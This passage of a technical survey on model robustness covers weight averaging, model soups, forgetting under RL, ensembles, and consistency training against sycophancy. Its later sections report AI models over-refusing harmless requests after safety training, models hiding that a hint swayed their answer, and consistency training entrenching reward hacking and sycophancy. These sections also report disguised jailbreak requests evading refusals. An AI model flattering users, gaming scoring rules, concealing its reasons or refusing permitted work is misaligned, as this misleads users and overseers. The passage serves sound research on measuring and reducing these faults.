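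Wortsman and colleagues let fine-tuning do its damage and then partly reverse it. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single network of the same size, so running it takes no extra compute.

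The simplest case is when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. A network's output is linear in the weights of its last layer, so averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each category. Suppose that for a photograph of a lemon, the fine-tuned model scores "lemon" 4 points above "orange", while the original model scores it 1 point below. The average puts "lemon" ahead by 1.5. For a pencil sketch of a lemon, suppose the original model puts "lemon" ahead by 3 and the fine-tuned model puts it behind by 1. The average puts "lemon" ahead by 1, so it classifies both images correctly, although each model misclassifies one of them.

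This works because, in the example, each model is more confident on the kind of image it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. The gap between the scores of a model's top two categories was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and larger for the original model under shift.

With α = 0.5, the averaged models compare with the others like this:

| | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
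|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of original and last-layer version | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Average of original and all-layer version | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model in the last row scores higher in both columns than either of the models it combines. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging also raised accuracy by 6.2 points on photographs from unfamiliar wildlife cameras and by 3.5 points on satellite images from other regions. The original CLIP scored below 30% on both of these tasks, so averaging helped even when the starting model was weak.

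WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other could differ by as much as 8 points under shift, so a developer who compares settings on ordinary validation data can easily pick a fragile model. WiSE-FT leaves the developer less to choose, because α = 0.5 was close to the best value across a range of experiments.

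### Why averaging can work in a nonlinear network

Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. For example, a small network might have two hidden units, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. In the first network, unit 1 takes x₁, unit 2 takes x₂, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the second, unit 1 takes x₂, unit 2 takes x₁, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. The two networks compute the same function. But each unit's output weight is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so both weights average to 0 and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

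In two networks trained from different random starts, many units in the same position will respond to different features. A fine-tuned network starts from the original, so a unit that responded to wheels before fine-tuning probably still does afterwards. If the weights have also moved only a little, the output changes almost in proportion to the change in weights, so averaging the two networks' weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs. If only the last layer differs, the results are identical.

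This account is plausible but incomplete. Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights, but they describe the exact shape of the error along such lines as an open problem. Their experiments covered only image classification, and the method needs an original model that can already attempt the task.

### Averaging many fine-tuned models

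Developers normally fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version with the highest validation accuracy and delete the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average the versions instead:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

A uniform soup includes every version in S. A greedy soup starts with the most accurate version and tries the rest in descending order of accuracy, adding each one only if the average's validation accuracy doesn't fall. This keeps out versions whose settings were so poor that they would make the average less accurate.

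They made soups from 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model. For comparison, they also built a conventional ensemble, which runs the models separately and averages their outputs:

| | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single version | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |

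The greedy soup almost matches the ensemble but takes only as much compute to run as a single model. The first two rows again show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, since versions half a point apart on ImageNet are four points apart under shift. Averaging the versions reduces a developer's risk of picking one that does poorly under shift.

The gains were much smaller for a stronger model. With a very large image model pretrained on about three billion images, the greedy soup beat the best single version by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.3 points under shift. The only extra work was testing the averages, but these results give no reason to expect large gains from soups when the pretrained model is already very robust.

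### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

A language model keeps the same last layer from task to task, so fine-tuning doesn't add a randomly initialized one. The model can still lose abilities that the new training data doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tests for forgetting cover unrelated tasks, while tests of accuracy under shift use altered versions of the same task. Users notice both problems, though, when a company tunes a model for chemistry questions and it gets worse at following instructions.

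In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no penalty for departing from the original model. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction-following.

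Comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning depend heavily on the settings, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the older abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing more of the older abilities, and the difference was largest for mathematics.

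Their explanation is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The table shows four models' probabilities for each answer, and how far each model is from the original, with the original as q:

| | A | B | C | KL divergence |
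|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Keeps only its own right answers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Imitates examples that all give A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Imitates examples that all give B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

The last three models are perfectly accurate, but the one that imitates B has moved seven times as far as the one that keeps its own right answers. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model itself produces, so it tends to end up near the second row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, it reaches the closest perfectly accurate solution. With supervised fine-tuning, the solution depends on the examples used.

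To check whether the divergence predicts forgetting, they used a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. They fine-tuned it on the digits and measured how well it still recognised clothes. The divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

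In the most informative test, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. So the benefit comes from the answers a model learns from, and a developer can get it with either method.

### What is still in dispute

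According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but explained it differently. They attributed it to learning from wrong answers, which GRPO trains the model to make less likely and supervised fine-tuning doesn't use.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with two more methods on the chemistry questions. One reinforced the model's own right answers, ignored the wrong ones, and behaved like GRPO. The other learned from right and wrong answers that came from outside the model, and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This is fairly strong evidence against the rival explanation that learning from wrong answers makes the difference, but it comes from one task and one small model.

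The theory also doesn't cover the best predictor of forgetting, which was the divergence of the original model from the new one. It concerns the divergence in the other direction, of the new model from the original, as in the table above. This may not matter much, because the two were almost equally good predictors in the small network, explaining 96% and 93% of the variance respectively. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

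A developer can still use the result where a program can check answers, by sampling many answers from the model and fine-tuning it on the correct ones. This can't teach the model something it never gets right, because there would be no correct answers to train on. Model B from the first section, which always fails the same 30% of tasks, would need examples from another source, and training on those would probably make it forget more.

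### Ensembles and cheaper versions of them

Changing the architecture can also help by showing when a model's predictions are likely to be unreliable. An ensemble consists of several models trained separately on the same task, often with different random starts or samples of the data. Averaging their predictions usually improves accuracy a little, and disagreement among the models can indicate that a prediction is likely to be wrong.

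Suppose two models estimate the probability that a satellite image shows a flood. If both say 50%, they agree that the image is ambiguous. If one says 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, but each model is sure of itself and at least one is badly wrong. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, separates the two cases:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

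Here p̄ is the average prediction. The total is 0.69 in both cases, but it is all ambiguity in the first, while the second has 0.06 ambiguity and 0.64 disagreement (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). High disagreement is a useful warning sign, since models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones.

The drawback is cost, because an ensemble of four takes four times the computation and memory of one model. BatchEnsemble reduces this by sharing most of the weights. All the members use one weight matrix W, and each member i multiplies it, entry by entry, by a simple matrix of its own:

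$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries, while r_i and s_i have 1,000 each. Four members therefore add 8,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the size of W, whereas a full ensemble of four would add three million.

Ensembles of large language models can be similarly efficient. Developers often fine-tune these models by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Several adapters can share one copy of the model, so an ensemble of them takes little extra memory, although each member still needs its own pass through the model. The members also share everything learned in pretraining, so they may well make the same mistakes as a result. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among models pretrained separately.

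### Last layers that account for distance

A model with an ordinary last layer tends to become more confident as an input gets further from the training data. Suppose its score for "flood" is 4, which corresponds to 98% confidence. If an image unlike any in the training data produces the same features at twice the strength, the score doubles to 8 and confidence rises to 99.97%.

A Gaussian process last layer adds an estimate of variance, s², which is small near the training data and grows with distance from it. For a choice between two categories, a common approximation divides the score m by a number that grows with the variance:

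$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where σ turns a score into a probability. With a score of 4, the model's confidence is 98% when s² is 0 and 75% when s² is 30. The answer stays the same, but a user can see that it is less certain.

The last layer measures distance between features, not between raw inputs. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the last layer will assign both the same confidence.

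Some inputs are uncertain because people disagree about the right label, and more training data won't remove that uncertainty. A heteroscedastic last layer handles these inputs by estimating how noisy the label is for each one.

### What each part of Plex added

*Plex* (Tran, Liu et al., 2022) was the most thorough early attempt to combine these parts with large pretrained models. Its vision model has up to 325 million parameters and its language model up to 880 million, both small by today's standards. Both models use BatchEnsemble. The vision model adds a heteroscedastic last layer, and the language model adds a Gaussian process last layer. The tests covered 40 datasets and included calibration, accuracy under shift, abstention and learning from a few examples.

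Averaged over all the measures, the full combinations ranked first for both images and text. BatchEnsemble worked best when the vision model used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The new last layers helped about as much when added only for fine-tuning, so a developer can add one to an existing model.

Individual tests were less tidy. In one, the language model sorted customers' requests into known types, and its uncertainty had to reveal requests of a type it had never seen. The scores below are the chance that an unknown request gets a higher uncertainty than a known one:

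| | Unrelated requests | Similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.987 | 0.877 |
| Gaussian process last layer | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| Both (Plex) | 0.997 | 0.890 |
| Full ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.998 | 0.917 |

Plex's parts help on average, but the benefit of combining them isn't the sum of their separate benefits. Adding the Gaussian process layer to BatchEnsemble made the result slightly worse. Monte Carlo dropout, an older method that switches off random parts of the network and averages several runs, did best on the harder test. On retina scans from another country, the heteroscedastic layer alone did better than the whole of Plex when the model could pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

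### Is it the architecture, or the scale and the data?

Tran and colleagues also varied the size of the model and its pretraining data, which makes it possible to compare the architecture with both. In five tests of whether an image model could recognise that a picture belonged to none of its categories, the plain large model beat the medium-sized Plex every time. Three of the five:

| Known and unknown images | Plex, small | Plex, medium | Plain, large | Plex, large |
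|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.957 | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| ImageNet and Places365 | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.831 |

Increasing the model size from small to large added 3 to 9 points on these tests, while switching from the plain large model to the large Plex added 0.2 to 2.5. Moving up one model size took about four times as much computation, roughly the same as an ensemble of four smaller models, and the larger single model tended to beat the ensemble.

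Pretraining data mattered too. Models pretrained on Google's large private image collection did better overall than those pretrained on a smaller public one, and reliability tended to be lowest on the datasets least like the pretraining images. On retina scans, an extreme case, a much smaller network trained only on such scans reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the large Plex and 88.7% for the plain large model with the same pretraining.

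Calibration is the main exception. In the language tests, the choice of uncertainty method affected calibration more than model size did, and the medium-sized Plex was better calibrated on average than the plain large model. Good pretraining performance predicted most measures well, but not calibration.

The evidence therefore suggests that scale and data contributed most to accuracy under shift and to recognising unfamiliar images. Architecture contributed less to these, but had more effect on how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Training can also improve stated confidence directly, by rewarding models when it is accurate. Whether that makes special layers unnecessary is a separate question. All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the balance could be different in current models.

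### Flagging unreliable satellite maps

More recent work uses some of the same signals to decide when to discard a prediction. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, apply the idea to Earth observation, where a foundation model pretrained on satellite images helps to map burnt land, floods and landslides. Such a model may do badly in deserts or polar regions if its pretraining data contained few of them. SHRUG-FM leaves the foundation model alone and collects three kinds of warning:

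- **The place.** The system looks up physical facts about the location, such as its elevation and land cover, and computes where they rank among the pretraining locations. It also checks how many pretraining images came from nearby.
- **The features.** It groups the pretraining images into 64 clusters by their features and measures how far the new image is from the nearest cluster's centre, relative to what is typical for that cluster. A distance of 6 in a cluster where the average is 2 gives a score of 3.
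- **The prediction.** An ensemble of models for the final mapping step provides the two kinds of uncertainty described above, ambiguity and disagreement.

A decision tree, at most three levels deep, combines these signals to accept or reject each map. An analyst can read the tree to see why it rejected a map, for instance because the ensemble disagreed and the features were unfamiliar.

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues count a map as a failure if its F1 score is below 0.6 (0.5 for landslides). The table shows the share of failures among the maps that remain after discarding the least trustworthy ones, using either the full system or the ensemble's disagreement alone:

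| | Burnt land | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All maps | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| Best 75%, disagreement alone | 22.8% | 13.9% | 47.1% |
| Best 75%, SHRUG-FM | 22.3% | 14.9% | 47.1% |
| Best 50%, disagreement alone | 13.7% | 10.8% | 41.2% |
| Best 50%, SHRUG-FM | 9.0% | 10.7% | 42.5% |

Discarding half the maps cuts failures by more than two thirds for burnt land and by half for floods. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues claim that the combined system consistently beats any single signal, but with a quarter or half of the maps discarded, it clearly does so only for burnt land at the half level. With a quarter discarded, a score based on the features alone left fewer failures on burnt land (20.3%) than the combined system did. Averaged over every possible share of discarded maps, the combined system does perform best on all three tasks. For floods, most of that advantage probably comes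 from discarding more than half of the maps, which few disaster agencies could accept. The landslide results are weak evidence either way, because the test set has only 68 images.

Most of the tree's ability to recognise failed maps seems to come from the ensemble's signals. Without them, the tree's score for recognising failed flood maps fell from 0.725 to 0.524, where 0.5 is guessing. Without the facts about the place, its score for recognising failed maps of burnt land rose from 0.791 to 0.84. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suspect that these facts add noise when there is little data to train the tree, but keep them because they help an analyst understand a rejection.

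The first two kinds of warning require information about the pretraining data, which developers don't always release. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest that developers publish the model with the cluster centres and a summary of the physical features, which would take far less space than the images.

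## Can a model be trained to answer equivalent requests alike?

SHRUG-FM catches doubtful predictions after a model has made them. Consistency training tries to prevent some of them by teaching a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains irrelevant material. Data augmentation has a similar aim but needs a label for each example. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to a plain version of the prompt.

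Researchers have mostly used this training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. Sycophancy makes a model unreliable because two people who ask the same question can get different answers if one of them mentions a hunch. The model is then least likely to correct the people who most need it, those whose hunch is wrong. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on four sets of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, Llama 3.1 8B gave up about 70% of its correct answers on average, and Qwen3 8B gave up 17%.

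### One sum, with and without a hint

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of prompts. In one example, the clean prompt asks what 2 + 2 is and offers two options, (A) 5 and (B) 4. In the wrapped prompt, the user says they like answer A before asking the same question. Their preference has no bearing on the sum, so both prompts should get the same answer.

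Output matching, which Chua and colleagues proposed under the name bias-augmented consistency training, records the model's answer y to the clean prompt. It then fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid p_{\text{clean}})$$

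Here θ₀ is the model before this training, and π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to each token. Suppose the original model answers (B) to the clean prompt but gives (B) only a 30% chance when the user likes A. If the answer is a single token, the loss is −log 0.30 = 1.20, and it falls to 0.05 once the model gives (B) a 95% chance. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so if the original model had answered (A) to the clean prompt, the same training would have reinforced (A).

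Activation matching, Irpan and colleagues' own method, works on the model's internal states instead. At every layer l and token t, a language model holds a long list of numbers, h, which later layers use. The loss is the average squared distance between these lists for the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|T|\,|L|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{l\in L}\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

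L is the set of layers. T contains only the tokens in the ending that both prompts share, which in the example are the question and its two options. If a state had just two numbers, (1.0, 0.2) for the clean prompt and (0.4, 1.0) for the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Training moves the wrapped state towards the clean one, which stays fixed.

Before training any model this way, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean prompt's states into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. The remaining errors may have occurred because the model could still attend to the hint while writing its answer.

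### Why the answers should be fresh

A developer could instead fine-tune on a stored set of good answers, but these go out of date. If the developer's guidelines have changed, training on the old answers teaches the model outdated rules. Imitating answers from a weaker model can also make the new model worse. Answers that the current model has just produced follow its current guidelines and match its ability.

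Irpan and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions from three existing datasets and tested on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The first number in the table is how often the model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and the second is its accuracy on the unaltered questions, both in percent. The stored answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
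|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.1 / 65.9 | 67.8 / 81.4 | 86.0 / 90.3 |
| Output matching | 74.0 / 66.0 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 |
| Activation matching | 73.3 / 66.5 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 |
| Stored answers | 64.0 / 65.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

Output matching and activation matching each made the two Gemma models about 12 points less sycophantic without reducing their knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less sycophantic to begin with and improved little. Output matching reduced its sycophancy by three points and its accuracy by about one. Activation matching lowered its accuracy by more than two points, and the drop in sycophancy, less than one point, was within the margin of error. Training Flash on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers lowered its accuracy by 24 points.

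Even the model's own answers can become stale, since output matching collects them once, before training starts. They are also answers to the clean prompt, so they may differ from anything the model would write after reading the wrapped one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore let the model answer the wrapped prompt afresh at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and scores each token of that answer:

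$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{clean}})$$

If the model in training gives a token a 60% probability and the frozen copy gives it 10%, then δ = log(0.6/0.1) = log 6 ≈ 1.79, and training makes the token less likely.

Before training, three open-weight models chose the user's wrong answer on an average of 15.4% of questions. Training on fixed answers reduced this to 11.2%, and training on fresh answers reduced it to 8.1%. Fixed answers also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, whereas fresh answers kept them within about 7 points of the original. This difference fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when trained on answers they would already be likely to give. Sampling fresh answers requires more compute at each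 training step.

### Refusing too much

The same training can help a model recognise a harmful request in disguise, so that it refuses the disguised request as well as the plain one. Irpan and colleagues collected between 830 and 1,330 pairs of requests for which the original model refused the plain version but not the disguised one, then trained on them. They also measured over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, on two tests whose requests look harmful but aren't. The last column averages the results of those two tests.

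| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Disguised requests that succeeded, ClearHarm | Disguised requests that succeeded, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 93.8% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 75.5% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 88.3% |
| Stored answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 85.0% |

Output matching stopped nearly all the disguised requests on ClearHarm, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model declined from about 6% to about 25%. Activation matching caused fewer refusals, but more than half of the ClearHarm requests still succeeded.

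An ordinary user would see far fewer refusals than these figures suggest, because few ordinary requests look harmful. The two tests of over-refusal are also small, with 86 and 105 requests, but the drop in helpfulness is too large to be due to chance. It probably occurred because every target in the training set was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have had a low training loss. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers, as developers commonly do, would fix this, but they did not test it. They also chose settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some of the other settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less.

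Results for the other models suggest that the drop in harmless requests answered varies by model. With output matching, the success rate on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell only from 95.0% to 91.2%.

The last row of the table also weakens the case for fresh answers. In that row, the model trained on stored answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation, answered more harmless requests than the model trained on its own answers, but stopped fewer attacks. Irpan and colleagues accept that their evidence on this point is mixed. Old answers may do little damage when the model that wrote them is only slightly weaker than the one being trained.

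### Paraphrases, where no version is the clean one

When versions of a question differ in phrasing rather than in an added hint, no version is obviously the one to copy. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead. The model answers every version, and if more than half of the answers agree, that answer becomes the training target for all versions. Otherwise, the method skips the question. A second loss takes the versions where the model gave a different answer or was unsure, and moves its probabilities towards those on the versions where it gave the majority answer most confidently.

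Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, and each of ten wordings of a question independently has a 70% chance of getting the right answer, as with model A in the first section. The right answer wins a majority on 85% of questions and the wrong one on about 5%, with ties on the rest. Training the model on the majority answers should therefore make it both more consistent and more accurate.

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings or formats each. On average, agreement between versions rose by 11.6% and the F1 score by 8.9%, although the training used no correct labels. Most of the F1 improvement came from the voting step, which raised the score by 8.4% without the second loss. Swarm distillation, an older method that pulls the answers to all versions towards their plain average, left agreement almost unchanged. Models trained on one dataset and tested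 on another had a higher F1 score than the untrained model in 74 of 80 cases.

### Matching attention, or only the rate of an answer

Two papers from June 2026 change what a model is trained to match across equivalent prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) targets two parts of each layer. The first method applies to attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and makes these proportions similar for the clean and wrapped prompts. The second applies to the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. It compares the direction of the internal states but not their size, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as identical.

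Both reduced sycophancy more than output matching did on a kind of prompt left out of training. But Gemma 3 27B also tends to produce increasingly distressed replies when a user rejects its answers up to 20 times in a row, and only output matching reduced these replies, almost eliminating them. All three methods that match internal states made them more frequent than before training. Developers therefore can't assume a method that works against one kind of irrelevant pressure will work against another.

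*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect of training a model to copy whole answers. The answer to the clean prompt doesn't mention a hint, because that prompt contains none, so the model also learns not to mention hints. In the paper's tests, output matching made models less likely to acknowledge a hint when it had still changed their answer. This makes errors harder to catch. A reader can discount an answer if the model writes that it chose A because the user prefers A, but not if the model invents another reason.

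Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning and rewards only the final choice. Let p be the share of rollouts that choose the hinted option when the hint is present, and p_ref the share when it is absent. With T = 1 for a rollout that chooses the hinted option and T = 0 otherwise, its reward is

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

If the model chooses the hinted option in 40% of rollouts with the hint and 5% without it, a rollout that chooses it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other rollout gets +0.14. GRPO then makes the hinted choice rarer until the two rates match. The reasoning before the choice does not affect the reward, so the model can still mention the hint.

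Rate matching reduced hint-following on kinds of hint not used in training as much as output matching did for Llama 3.1 8B, and more for gpt-oss-20b. It mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention hints, except for gpt-oss-20b on the hint used in training. It needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for output matching, but it sampled 256 answers to each question, or 16,384 in total.

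### Making errors uniform

The main objection to consistency training is that it preserves whatever the model already does. Suppose a model gets one yes/no question right in seven of ten wordings and another in three of ten. If training on majority votes succeeds, the model gets the first right every time and the second wrong every time. Its average accuracy is still 50%, but its score for consistency of outcome, described in the first section, rises from 0.16 to a perfect 1. Users can no longer discover the second error by rephrasing the question.

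Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. To address this, they filter the training data to keep only prompts on which the original model behaves well. This is practical for refusals, because another model can identify them. For factual questions, filtering would require the right answers, and consistency training would lose much of its appeal if someone had to supply them. Han and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since it needs a clean prompt to which the original model responds well.

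Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the objection by giving open-weight models faults on purpose. They fine-tuned each model to show one of four faults, applied consistency training and measured how the rate of the fault changed. The table gives the average change in percentage points over 20 runs:

| Fault | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
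| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful examples | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a spurious feature | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy got worse, as the objection predicts. The evidence that it worsened is strong for activation matching, which reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, and weak for output matching, which reduced it in 7. The changes for spurious features could also be due to chance.

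However, the simple form of the objection can't explain why the first two faults became much rarer. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces only consistent faults. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, whereas attempts to exploit a scoring rule vary a lot between answers. When Africa and Mani retrained models on the models' own answers, without selecting or comparing any, scoring exploits again became rarer and sycophancy hardly changed.

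These results seem to contradict Irpan and colleagues' finding that the same two methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. It is unclear how, because the clean prompt in their published example only asks for a greatest common divisor and gives the model no opinion to agree with. The starting model clearly matters, though. Among Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but had almost no effect on the versions that Meta had already tuned as assistants. Applying it to a finished assistant is therefore less risky than applying it earlier. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for safety again afterwards.

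### Ignoring context that matters

A model that has learned to disregard what users add to a question may also disregard suggestions that are correct or come with evidence.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models on the same data with four methods (output, activation, attention and rate matching). They added hints to questions that the models got wrong, naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for right hints as for wrong ones. Earlier tests of these methods did not show this because they used only wrong hints.

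The models also hadn't learned to ignore hints in general. All the training hints came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, activation and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. Putting the training hints in several positions made output matching work for hints at the end too, but it didn't make the models better at telling right hints from wrong ones. Correcting the training answers whenever the hint was right didn't do so either, and mostly weakened the effect of the training on both kinds of hint.

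Training a model to resist user pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence, which should count for more than a bare hint. Ma and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a right answer when the user objects without evidence (unsupported yielding) and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note (rational updating). They used DPO, the preference method from the section on worst-served groups, to train models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's yielding by 33 points but also cut its updating by 54. Training on both behaviours together reduced yielding there by 26 points without hurting updating. Across all four models and four datasets, however, joint training failed to improve both in 7 of 16 cases.

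Current frontier models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models a claim that contradicted their answer and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert. The claim was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim less often than Claude Sonnet 5 whichever source it came from. It adopted the user's claim in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Sonnet, which makes it look far less sycophantic, but it also adopted the trustworthy source's claim in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

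Opus may simply have been more confident in its answers, and half of the claims should have been rejected. Shapira and colleagues therefore also changed one model at a time by telling it not to defer to the user. The models also became less willing to follow other sources, which the instruction didn't mention. The drop in deference to other sources was closely correlated with the drop in deference to the user (0.87 for the frontier models).

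Training won't teach a model which hints to trust if ignoring them all gives the lowest loss. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, 80% of the hints were wrong, and even when a hint was right, the target was the model's own answer without it, which was often wrong. They point to Wang and colleagues (2026), who instead used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Those models continued to perform well when the hint was right. But this approach again requires knowing the correct answers, which consistency training was meant to avoid.

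## Can reinforcement learning turn occasional success into regular success?

Consistency training can make a model repeat its errors because it doesn't test whether answers are right. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards bases the reward on correctness, so it can make right answers more frequent and wrong ones rarer. It is therefore the obvious method to try on model A from the first section, which solves each task in 70% of attempts. How well it works depends partly on how the objective defines success.

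### Three objectives

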